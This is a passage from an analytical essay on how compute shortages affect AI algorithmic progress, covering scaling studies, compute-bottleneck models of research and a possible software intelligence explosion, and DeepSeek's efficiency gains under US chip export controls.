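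The 2017 translation results provide a rough check on the fitted curves beyond the tested range. The smaller Transformer, trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, matched a rival that had used about 23 times as much compute. The larger one, trained with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, matched a rival that had used about 52 times as much. At those amounts of compute, the curves predict gains over an LSTM of roughly 90 and 175 times. The rivals were not all LSTMs and the task was different, but the translation results and the curves both show a large gain that grows with scale. The curves may somewhat overstate its size.

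Other studies give conflicting results on the slopes. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech. Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared several translation designs, including an LSTM-Transformer hybrid, and found little difference in slope. The direction of the MIT result seems fairly reliable for language models up to perhaps 10^19 FLOP. Beyond that, the gain could easily be ten times larger or smaller than the curves suggest.

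The nearest thing to an independent test is *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026). Patel and Han took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss, because losses on different texts are not comparable. Six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, and six years of better data gave a 12-fold gain. Changing both together gave about a 15-fold gain, far less than the 44-fold product of the separate gains.

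This result fits the MIT finding that refinements since the Transformer have brought only modest gains at small scale, but it doesn't test the main claim, because every recipe tested used a Transformer. Patel and Han also think they may have missed gains that appear only at large scale, since much work on model design has gone into keeping very large runs stable. A recipe that prevents a crash in a month-long run on 100,000 chips shows no benefit in a small run that wouldn't have crashed anyway.

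The gains from some data improvements may instead shrink with scale. Small models have little capacity, so the quality of their training text matters a lot, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites "A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering", which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Researchers limited to small tests during a shortage could therefore overrate a method as well as underrate it. The Epoch AI essayist quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that lots of new methods look good at small scale but not at large scale.

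The MIT study also covers only methods from before 2024 and may have missed some whose gains depend on scale. It assumes a constant twofold gain for mixture of experts, but Forethought points to later papers that found gains of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP, growing with compute in both cases. The largest recent gains probably came from training models to reason by rewarding correct answers. This works only if the model sometimes gets the answer right, so it would probably have been useless on a model as weak as GPT-2. Forethought suspects that this method also depends on scale, but nobody has measured how its gain changes with compute.

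### What a freeze would hide, and what it would prevent

Suppose that during a freeze a laboratory discovers a method whose advantage over the Transformer grows with scale as fast as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. If the laboratory can only test the method at a ten-thousandth of full size, the test will understate the full-size gain by a factor of about 20. A method that shows no gain in the test would then cut the compute needed for a full-sized run by about 95%. In this case the shortage would hide progress, perhaps even from the laboratory itself.

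The effect is smaller but still noticeable if the laboratory can still run tests at the size of its last flagship model. When the two-year freeze described in the first section ends, training compute jumps 16-fold. The gain from the new method grows by a factor of 16^0.33, or about 2.5, so effective compute relative to the old methods jumps 40-fold instead of 16-fold.

The same evidence also suggests that less progress may build up during the freeze. The first section assumed that A keeps growing threefold a year, but part of its historical growth came from scaling up existing methods, which a freeze would stop. Patel and Han measured growth of 1.57-fold a year from recipes and data together at small, fixed amounts of compute. At that rate, A would grow 2.5-fold in a two-year freeze instead of 9-fold. Only a quarter of the normal growth in effective compute would continue, and the 16-fold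 jump from returning hardware would equal 18 months of progress instead of 13. Their measurement leaves out reasoning training, and with it probably most of the recent gains, so the true rate could be well above 1.57.

How much progress a shortage hides therefore depends mainly on whether anyone finds a new method during it that improves faster with scale than existing ones. About four such methods have appeared in a decade: the Transformer, Chinchilla rebalancing, and probably mixture of experts and reasoning training. A typical two-year shortage might hide one or none.

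A laboratory that wrongly drops such a method is also unlikely to lose it for long once compute is plentiful again. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer. At the scale of 2026, a good Transformer would be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient, so whoever tried it would notice the gain at once. But someone would still have to try it, so the jump in efficiency might come some time after the chips arrive.

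## Whether research continues when computing power is scarce

During the two-year freeze described in the first section, hidden progress builds up only if researchers keep finding better methods with the chips they already have. They find most of these methods by experiment. Someone proposes a change, trains a few models with it and checks whether the models improve. The more chips a useful experiment needs, the more a shortage slows this work.

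### What past inventions cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 methods found in leading open models. The models were Meta's Llama 3, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and three of their predecessors, chosen because their developers had described their training in detail. The list covers only methods used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each method, Barnett estimated the FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and added them up. The total for the original Transformer was 4 × 10^19 FLOP, all on one machine with eight GPUs.

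Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips where the papers gave it, because some methods need many chips at once but little running time. ZeRO, for example, saves memory by dividing a model's data among many GPUs. It doesn't change the result of the calculation, so its inventors could check it without training whole models, but they still used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations.

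Barnett found that a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s, would have excluded only about half of the methods. Barnett concludes from this that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Most of the innovations that fit under the cap are old, however. Excluding methods that took negligible compute, the FLOP used to develop each innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold a year. Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. Sorting Barnett's list by date shows how a fixed cap would have become more restrictive over time.

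| Cap on FLOP per innovation | 2014–2021 | 2022–2023 | 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 12 of 15 | 6 of 13 | 0 of 8 | 18 of 36 |
| 10^22 | 14 of 15 | 9 of 13 | 1 of 8 | 24 of 36 |
| 10^23 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 13 | 3 of 8 | 29 of 36 |

(Each cell gives the number of innovations that would have fitted under the cap.)

A cap of 10^21 FLOP would have allowed half the methods in the catalogue but none from 2024. The result for eight H100s has a similar weakness, since Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the methods, none from 2024. Barnett extrapolates the trend to a median of 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s in 2028, and accepts that caps at those levels may slow progress.

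Barnett mentions a possible cap of 10^21 FLOP a month. Under that cap, a laboratory could repeat the published Transformer experiments in about a day, but the experiments behind multi-token prediction, a 2024 method that trains a model to guess several words ahead, would take 32 years.

The catalogue also leaves out much of the compute that research uses, because it includes only published experiments on methods that worked. Based on the figures in the previous section, the two final Transformer models account for about two thirds of Barnett's total for the Transformer paper, which leaves little for ideas that the inventors tried and dropped. The first paper on a method also doesn't always show whether it works at scale. When DeepSeek checked fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to complete a gap in a text, it used more compute than the inventors had used.

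A simple count also gives a small refinement the same weight as the Transformer. A few scale-dependent methods probably produced most of the gains. Of these, the Transformer took far less compute than any cap in the table, but the Chinchilla experiments and DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts each took more than 10^23 FLOP. Barnett's list also omits reasoning training and anything closed laboratories have kept secret.

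An important bias in the other direction is that the totals overstate how much computing power researchers needed, because those with plenty of chips had little reason to save them. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier, and perhaps look for different kinds of methods. Barnett's evidence therefore shows that a shortage would not stop research altogether, but we can't use it to estimate how much research would slow down.

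### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expect a much larger effect. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives an AI agent software tasks and estimates how long skilled people need for the same tasks. The agent's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. From 2019 to 2025, the best time horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute grew at a steady rate.

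Their model has two equations. With H for the time horizon, C for training compute, A for algorithmic efficiency and X for the compute used in experiments, they are:

H = F(A × C)

yearly growth of A ∝ X^λ ÷ A^β

F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. In the second equation, more experimental compute speeds up research, and λ measures by how much. Research slows as A rises because researchers find the easy ideas first. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

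The derivation then takes three steps, with all growth rates on a logarithmic scale. If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%, then

growth of H = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

For A to grow at a steady rate, X^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so the growth of A settles at λ/β times the growth of X. Finally, if training and experiments keep constant shares of a laboratory's compute, C and X both grow at the rate of the total, and

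growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Since the time horizon and compute both grew steadily, γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving compute's growth rate halves the time horizon's growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, and Ho and Whitfill put λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI. With these values, the time horizon doubles about every 7 months if compute grows fourfold a year, and about every 14 months if compute doubles each year.

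To check the first equation, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are the same and only the training compute differs. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute along nearly parallel straight lines over about four orders of magnitude, flattening slightly at the top. This is reasonable support for a constant γ, but most of the time horizons were estimates from other benchmarks. The comparison also does not test the second equation, which matters most in a shortage.

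The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that growth then continues at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, an agent that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than it would without the slowdown. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. The forecast uses the seven-month doubling as its baseline, so a faster trend would bring the dates forward and shorten the delays.

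Epoch AI suggests that growth in compute may slow because larger expansions take longer. A laboratory can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but building a large data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result.

The length of the delays depends heavily on γ. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall with scale, as the flattening lines suggest it might, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made less difference. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI, halving compute growth cuts the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

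The second equation implies that research slows gradually when compute stops growing, whereas under the long-run rule capability would stop growing too. Suppose that A was growing threefold a year before the two-year freeze in the first section, and that experimental compute freezes along with training compute. During the freeze, A grows about 2.9-fold if λ is 1 and about fourfold if λ is 0.5. So some progress accumulates during the freeze even in a model where research depends only on compute, though much less than the ninefold growth assumed in the first section. When compute then rises 16-fold, research speeds up as well, and A at first grows about 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as it did before the freeze.

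### Researchers in place of chips

Whitfill and colleagues assume that extra researchers cannot make up for missing chips, which they acknowledge is contestable. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this assumption with a production function, a formula economists use to predict output from labour and equipment. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, and thereby their own improvement, without any new hardware.

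Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like lorries and drivers. With N for the amount of research labour, human or AI, X for compute, and both set to 1 today, the pace of research is

P = (½ × X^ρ + ½ × N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is above zero, labour and compute are substitutes, and adding researchers can raise the pace of research without limit. If it is below zero, they are complements, and the pace has a ceiling however many researchers there are. At zero, the formula becomes the square root of X × N, so the pace has no ceiling, but each added researcher raises it by less.

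If a laboratory gets 100 times as many AI researchers while compute stays fixed and ρ is −0.2, research becomes about six times as fast. In the formula, 100^(−0.2) is about 0.40, its average with 1 is 0.70, and 0.70^(−5) is about 6. The same formula also shows what happens when compute shrinks and the staff stays the same.

| ρ | Pace with 100 times the researchers | Ceiling with unlimited researchers | Pace with a tenth of the compute |
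|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none | 0.32 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 | 0.28 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 0.24 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.18 |

(Today's pace is 1.)

The value of ρ greatly affects how far an intelligence explosion could go, but it matters much less in a shortage. With a tenth of the compute, research runs at between 18% and 32% of its old pace in every row. These figures assume equal weights on labour and compute, but unless the true weights are very unequal, a severe shortage slows research a lot without stopping it.

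Sceptics cite measurements from elsewhere in the economy, such as Epoch AI's example of an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4, which would limit AI research to about six times its present pace. Forethought replies that such estimates come from small changes in the ratio of labour to equipment, often only about twofold, and count additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, businesses also reorganise to use more of whatever is plentiful, and estimates of ρ are closer to zero. AI researchers can often learn from small models, whereas a washing-machine factory can't test its ideas on a miniature production line. Forethought's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, meaning a rise of at least five orders of magnitude in effective compute within a year on existing hardware.

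Much of the disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be to be useful. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms don't make more of those possible. Forethought points out that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is a strong reply, although laboratories also hired rapidly in those years, and the extra staff may have partly made up for having fewer large experiments.

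A hardware freeze would ease this problem, because if the largest runs stop growing, a laboratory can still run as many experiments near that size as before. The difficulty comes when the freeze ends and compute jumps 16-fold, which makes those experiments small compared with the new largest runs.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour and compute replace each other in AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when compute became far cheaper relative to salaries. If a company responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests labour and compute are substitutes.

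They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to staff rises when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. Compute and staff are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Using raw compute, they got 2.58. When they instead measured compute by how many experiments of the largest size a company could run, they got −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra large experiments.

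Twenty-seven data points, one for each company and year, are too few to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, the quantity that matters most here, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant over time, but nobody knows whether it did.

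Later work has not settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. The paper also notes that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs in some cases, and may learn to do it better. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model published in October 2026, leaves limits on experimental compute to future research.

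Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI systems already contribute enough to research to keep progress accelerating without more compute or staff. For that, each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive after a gain of roughly 16 points. That works out at 9% a point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. By this calculation, AI labour could not yet replace growing compute, although the productivity gain per point seems to be rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration a very loose first draft and say the evidence for any single bottleneck, including experiments, is not overwhelming.

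### Research teams short of chips

Even Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, rations them among its own researchers. In *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026), Bryan Catanzaro, who leads Nvidia's applied deep learning research, said his team's main complaint was wanting more GPUs and higher limits on its use of AI. When he asks for more GPUs, chief executive Jensen Huang may answer that they are already sold. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described allocating GPUs there as "pain and suffering".

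Catanzaro says this scarcity drives the work to make Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, more efficient. That fits Barnett's expectation that researchers would adapt to a shortage. But this is one manager's account, and we can't know what the same team would have found with more chips.

The complaint about limits on AI use also shows that AI researchers need chips, which the example of 100 times as many researchers leaves out. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. During a shortage, a chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment, so a laboratory that adds AI labour must take chips from its experiments or from some other use.

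A laboratory might also protect its flagship model by cutting experiments. Epoch AI expected that developers could give training a larger share of their compute and so keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in their total compute slowed. Outsiders would then see new models improve on schedule while research was already slowing down, and would overestimate the underlying rate of progress, whereas an overhang would lead them to underestimate it.

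A long shortage may also change which methods researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have found so many methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. With compute fixed for years, they would have little reason to search for such methods and no way to test them properly. They might instead keep improving small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Those improvements would reach users during the shortage, in models that fit the available chips, leaving much less hidden progress to appear when new chips arrive.

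## DeepSeek under chip export controls

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and Chinese AI developers have worked under a shortage ever since. The best known of these developers is DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that publishes its models along with long reports on how it trained them. Its record shows fairly clearly what one laboratory did with limited chips and how much of its progress outsiders could have seen.

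The first US rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which did AI arithmetic about as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed. In October 2023 the United States changed the rule so that a slow connection no longer exempted a fast chip, which ended legal sales of the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had more memory than the H100 but about a seventh of its arithmetic speed. The US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer.

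By then Beijing was restricting imports too. It blocked the H20 in 2025, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026). Both governments later approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, but as of late April 2026 Nvidia had shipped none to China because the two sides disagreed over the conditions. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a post on the blog Second Thoughts, Beijing also forbids companies to use imported chips where a domestic alternative exists, and smuggled chips fill many Chinese data centres. The US controls are therefore only part of the reason for the shortage, and smugglers get around them.

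### How DeepSeek's methods save compute and memory

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes three main savings, each easing a different hardware limit.

Mixture of experts reduces the number of operations. An ordinary Transformer uses every parameter to process every token (a word or piece of a word). V3 splits most of its layers into 256 small networks called experts, plus one shared expert that always runs. A router scores the 256 experts for each token, the eight with the highest scores process it, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (5.5%) on any one token.

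The chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters. The experts are spread across different chips, so tokens must be sent between them, and the H800 is slow at moving data between chips. The engineers found that V3 would spend about as long moving data between machines as computing. They wrote software that computes on one batch while another is in transit, and they limited each token to at most four machines. To keep the router from overloading some experts, the software adjusts their scores after each training step, slightly lowering the score of any expert that received too many tokens and raising the score of any that received too few.

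Multi-head latent attention saves memory. When a Transformer writes an answer, it looks back at every earlier token. To avoid recomputing them all, it stores two lists of numbers for each token in each layer, called the key and the value. In a long conversation this store, the KV cache, can fill much of a chip's memory. V3 instead computes one short list c from the token's internal state h and rebuilds the key k and value v from it when needed:

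c = W₁ × h,  k = W₂ × c,  v = W₃ × c

The W's are tables of numbers that the model learns in training. Only c and a small extra key for word order stay in memory. This shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so the same memory can hold up to 15 times as much conversation. The saving mainly helps inference and does little to make training cheaper.

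Low-precision training makes each operation faster. Large models usually train with 16-bit numbers, but V3 does most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so if one number in a group is unusually large, the scale has to stretch to include it and the small numbers round to zero. V3 therefore gives each group of 128 internal values its own scale, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own group. The H800 also adds up 8-bit products imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so the software moves the running total to a more precise format after every 128 terms. A few sensitive parts of the model stay at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

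### What 2.788 million GPU-hours bought

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, including 2.664 million for pretraining, and would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Josephson notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 matched or beat on many tests, took about 30.84 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100, about 11 times as many as V3.

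Epoch AI estimates that V3 also used about a tenth as many operations as comparable models. If both ratios are roughly right, the two companies' chips did about the same number of operations per hour, and nearly all of the saving came from doing fewer operations. That suggests mixture of experts was the main cause. The 8-bit arithmetic should have made V3's chips faster than Llama's, but the traffic between experts and the slower connections presumably cancelled most of that gain.

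DeepSeek states that the $5.576 million, which wrongly became famous as the price of a leading AI model, covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The figure is based on the price of renting chips, not on what the company paid for its own. It presumably also leaves out the cost of training the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

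These omissions could be large. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what share of V3's research and development compute went to the final run. If it was 10%, as OpenAI's reportedly was in 2024, DeepSeek used about 28 million GPU-hours to develop V3, which would take more than a year and a half on 2,048 chips.

V3 is also weaker evidence about the effects of chip scarcity than is commonly thought. DeepSeek trained it on chips that did arithmetic nearly as fast as an H100 and that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Josephson argues that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at scale, so a lab with far fewer chips might not have found them.

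### The reaction of January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. A week later Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in one day, cutting the company's market value by nearly $600 billion. Many investors had apparently concluded that if a Chinese company could do so much with so few chips, the world would need fewer chips.

Most of what surprised them was already public. The release list kept by DeepSeek (2026) supplies the exact dates below.

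| Date | Release | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | DeepSeekMoE paper | DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts |
| May 2024 | V2 | Latent attention |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite | An early version of the reasoning model |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | The 8-bit training method and the GPU-hours |
| 15 January 2025 | DeepSeek app | A chatbot for phones |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | The finished reasoning model and how DeepSeek trained it |

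The V3 report gave the low training cost at the end of December, almost a month before Nvidia's shares fell, and mentioned the R1 series by name. DeepSeek had not yet released the finished R1 or its training recipe, but outsiders had had two months to try the early version. The surprise therefore came mostly from people not reading about progress that was already public. The app probably drew more attention than any technical news, since it let people try the model for themselves.

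Investors also had to guess what the news meant for chip demand, and Epoch AI soon argued that they had guessed wrong. For a decade, the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year, while spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold. DeepSeek's main methods should also work in the largest models, which makes large training runs more attractive. Epoch AI granted that the pattern might not last. Spending on computers rose to about 1% of US GDP by 2000, then fell as the market became saturated.

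So far, events have favoured Epoch AI's side. According to Second Thoughts, rents for four-year-old H100s were rising by the second quarter of 2026 because customers wanted every chip available. When DeepSeek launched another very cheap model in September 2026, the shares that plunged were those of rival Chinese developers, including MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*.

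Epoch AI also claims that V3's efficiency was not highly unusual, but if efficiency improves threefold a year, a tenfold saving takes about two years, and V3 came out only five months after Llama 3.1 405B. Either DeepSeek was well ahead of the trend or Llama was a poor comparison, and the second explanation probably accounts for a good part of the gap. Meta had chosen a design in which all 405 billion parameters process every token, although mixture-of-experts models had existed for years.

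### Gains that US laboratories did not publish

A better comparison would be with the methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using at the time, but those companies publish little about them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to get the same result from less compute. Josephson quotes his figures for these gains, which are often about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. Ten gains of 1.2-fold would multiply to about sixfold if they did not overlap, but the MIT experiments described earlier suggest that such gains often overlap.

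If Amodei is right, DeepSeek was unusual mainly because it published, and more of the hidden progress was in the United States. He has an interest in this view, since his company competes with DeepSeek and he supports the export controls. Second Thoughts similarly calls it an exaggeration to say that Chinese start-ups have developed more efficient techniques. It estimates that the major US laboratories cut the cost of a given level of capability tenfold a year. Outsiders see these cuts mostly through prices, which are only indirect evidence about methods because they also depend on profit margins and newer chips.

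The view is plausible because US laboratories could read DeepSeek's reports and adopt whatever was useful, while DeepSeek could not read theirs. A US laboratory that combined DeepSeek's methods with its own unpublished ones would have been more efficient than either set alone would suggest, and nobody outside the laboratory could have measured that efficiency.

### From V3 to V4.1

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models on 24 April 2026 and V4.1-Flash on 10 September. The sizes in the table come from the V3 report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The last column covers only pretraining and uses the common rule of about six operations per active parameter per training token.

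| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training text (tokens) | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |

(V4.1-Flash also has 196 billion parameters in a separate lookup memory.)

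DeepSeek's largest published run, V4-Pro, used about three times as much pretraining compute as V3 did 16 months earlier. That is growth of a little over twofold a year, compared with the fourfold growth that the first section took as normal. V4-Pro also used only about a quarter of the operations that Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. One would expect this from a company short of chips, but it doesn't prove a shortage, because DeepSeek may have chosen to use more of its compute for reinforcement learning or serving users.

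Efficiency kept improving in the meantime. Before the later stages of training, V4.1-Flash performed about as well as V4-Pro on DeepSeek's own tests, using about 45% of the operations. The engineers credit better training data for part of this. For the later stages, they claim only more and better practice tasks, not a new algorithm.

The largest savings are in memory. V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes of long-range KV cache per token, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model. A million tokens therefore take about 0.9 gigabytes instead of about 390, or roughly 1% of one H800's memory instead of nearly five whole chips. The engineers achieved this by letting several layers share one cache and storing its numbers in 4 bits. They also divided the network in half. The lower half, with 8 billion active parameters, processes most of the user's text alone, and the two halves run together only to write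 the answer. The split suits AI agents, which read far more than they write.

These savings bring lower prices and longer conversations, and DeepSeek was using them in products within months. That fits the previous section's suggestion that a long shortage leads researchers to pursue gains they can use at once. But US companies also want to offer long conversations cheaply, so the shortage is probably not the only cause.

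### How far behind

The V4 engineers estimate that their best model trails the leading closed models by about three to six months in reasoning. Their tests of agents suggest a gap of five to seven months. In those tests, in April 2026, V4-Pro outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, and approached Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

Second Thoughts guesses that the lag is about 8 months, because Chinese models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. The reception of V4.1-Flash gives this some support. DeepSeek claims that the model matches closed frontier models on most benchmarks, though not on agent tasks that need expert scientific knowledge. Early outside tests reported by Franzen (2026) for VentureBeat suggested that it offered better value for money but no clear lead in capability.

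All these figures compare released models. If US laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, the real gap is wider.

DeepSeek's lag in months gives a rough estimate of how efficient its methods are. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the worked example, a six-month lag is a 3.5-fold gap in effective compute. Forethought puts today's largest training runs at 10^26 FLOP, ten times V4-Pro's compute. If DeepSeek is tenfold behind in compute but only 3.5-fold behind in effective compute, its methods are about three times as efficient as the leaders'. If the lag is eight months, they are about twice as efficient.

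That would be a real reserve that DeepSeek could use when it gets more chips, but its apparent efficiency may have a less flattering explanation. According to Second Thoughts, Chinese developers seem to rely heavily on US models, either by using them to generate training data or by concentrating on tasks at which US models have already succeeded. Such copying makes a follower look efficient because other developers have already found out what works. It would not help DeepSeek pull ahead with more chips, because US developers would no longer have better models to copy.

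### Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's queues

Chinese chips can now replace Nvidia's for at least part of DeepSeek's work. The Standard ranks Huawei's Ascend 950PR well above Nvidia's H20 and below its H200. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Ascend 950DT chips. Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 reports DeepSeek's figures from live use in *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*. With inputs averaging 98,000 tokens, the model typically starts to answer in 0.28 seconds and writes 138 tokens a second.

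The evidence on training is much thinner. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but struggling with training. That month, a Huawei-led team claimed to have post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 older Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training is the shorter stage after pretraining. In November, Alibaba's chief executive said the company was already training its next model on its own chips, but he did not give the scale.

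DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next large model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the report to a Chinese newspaper that cited industry sources, and Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) gives 2027 as the training date. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. They also note that only a fraction of Huawei's chips and memory meet the target specification, so supply may stay tight even if the design is good.

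In their view DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", and the company's service suggests the same. It charges double at peak hours. In October its servers were unreachable for about five hours, which some experts blamed on too little compute. The Straits Times says slowdowns and disruptions are increasing. From 16 November DeepSeek limited how long and how often free users could chat, to keep capacity for paying customers. An article in South Korea's OhmyNews, *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*, attributes those limits to a lack of chips and data centres.

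The immediate cause was a surge in demand. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many models, V4.1-Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens in the second week of November, four times as many as two months earlier. A week later, DeepSeek's models accounted for more than half of the tokens handled by the site's ten most-used models. Second Thoughts had argued in the spring that cheap Chinese models were winning few customers, but that is no longer true, at least on OpenRouter.

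DeepSeek may also be holding back a finished model. In September DeepSeek (2026) called V4.1-Flash the smallest model in a new family and began to phase out V4-Pro, redirecting its requests to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro arrives. On 8 November 凤凰网's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) claimed that V4.1-Pro was already in limited testing. The evidence was that the model then answering as V4-Pro passed 32 of one developer's 50 private tasks, up from 24 for the August version. But if DeepSeek was still redirecting those requests as announced, the developer may have tested V4.1-Flash.

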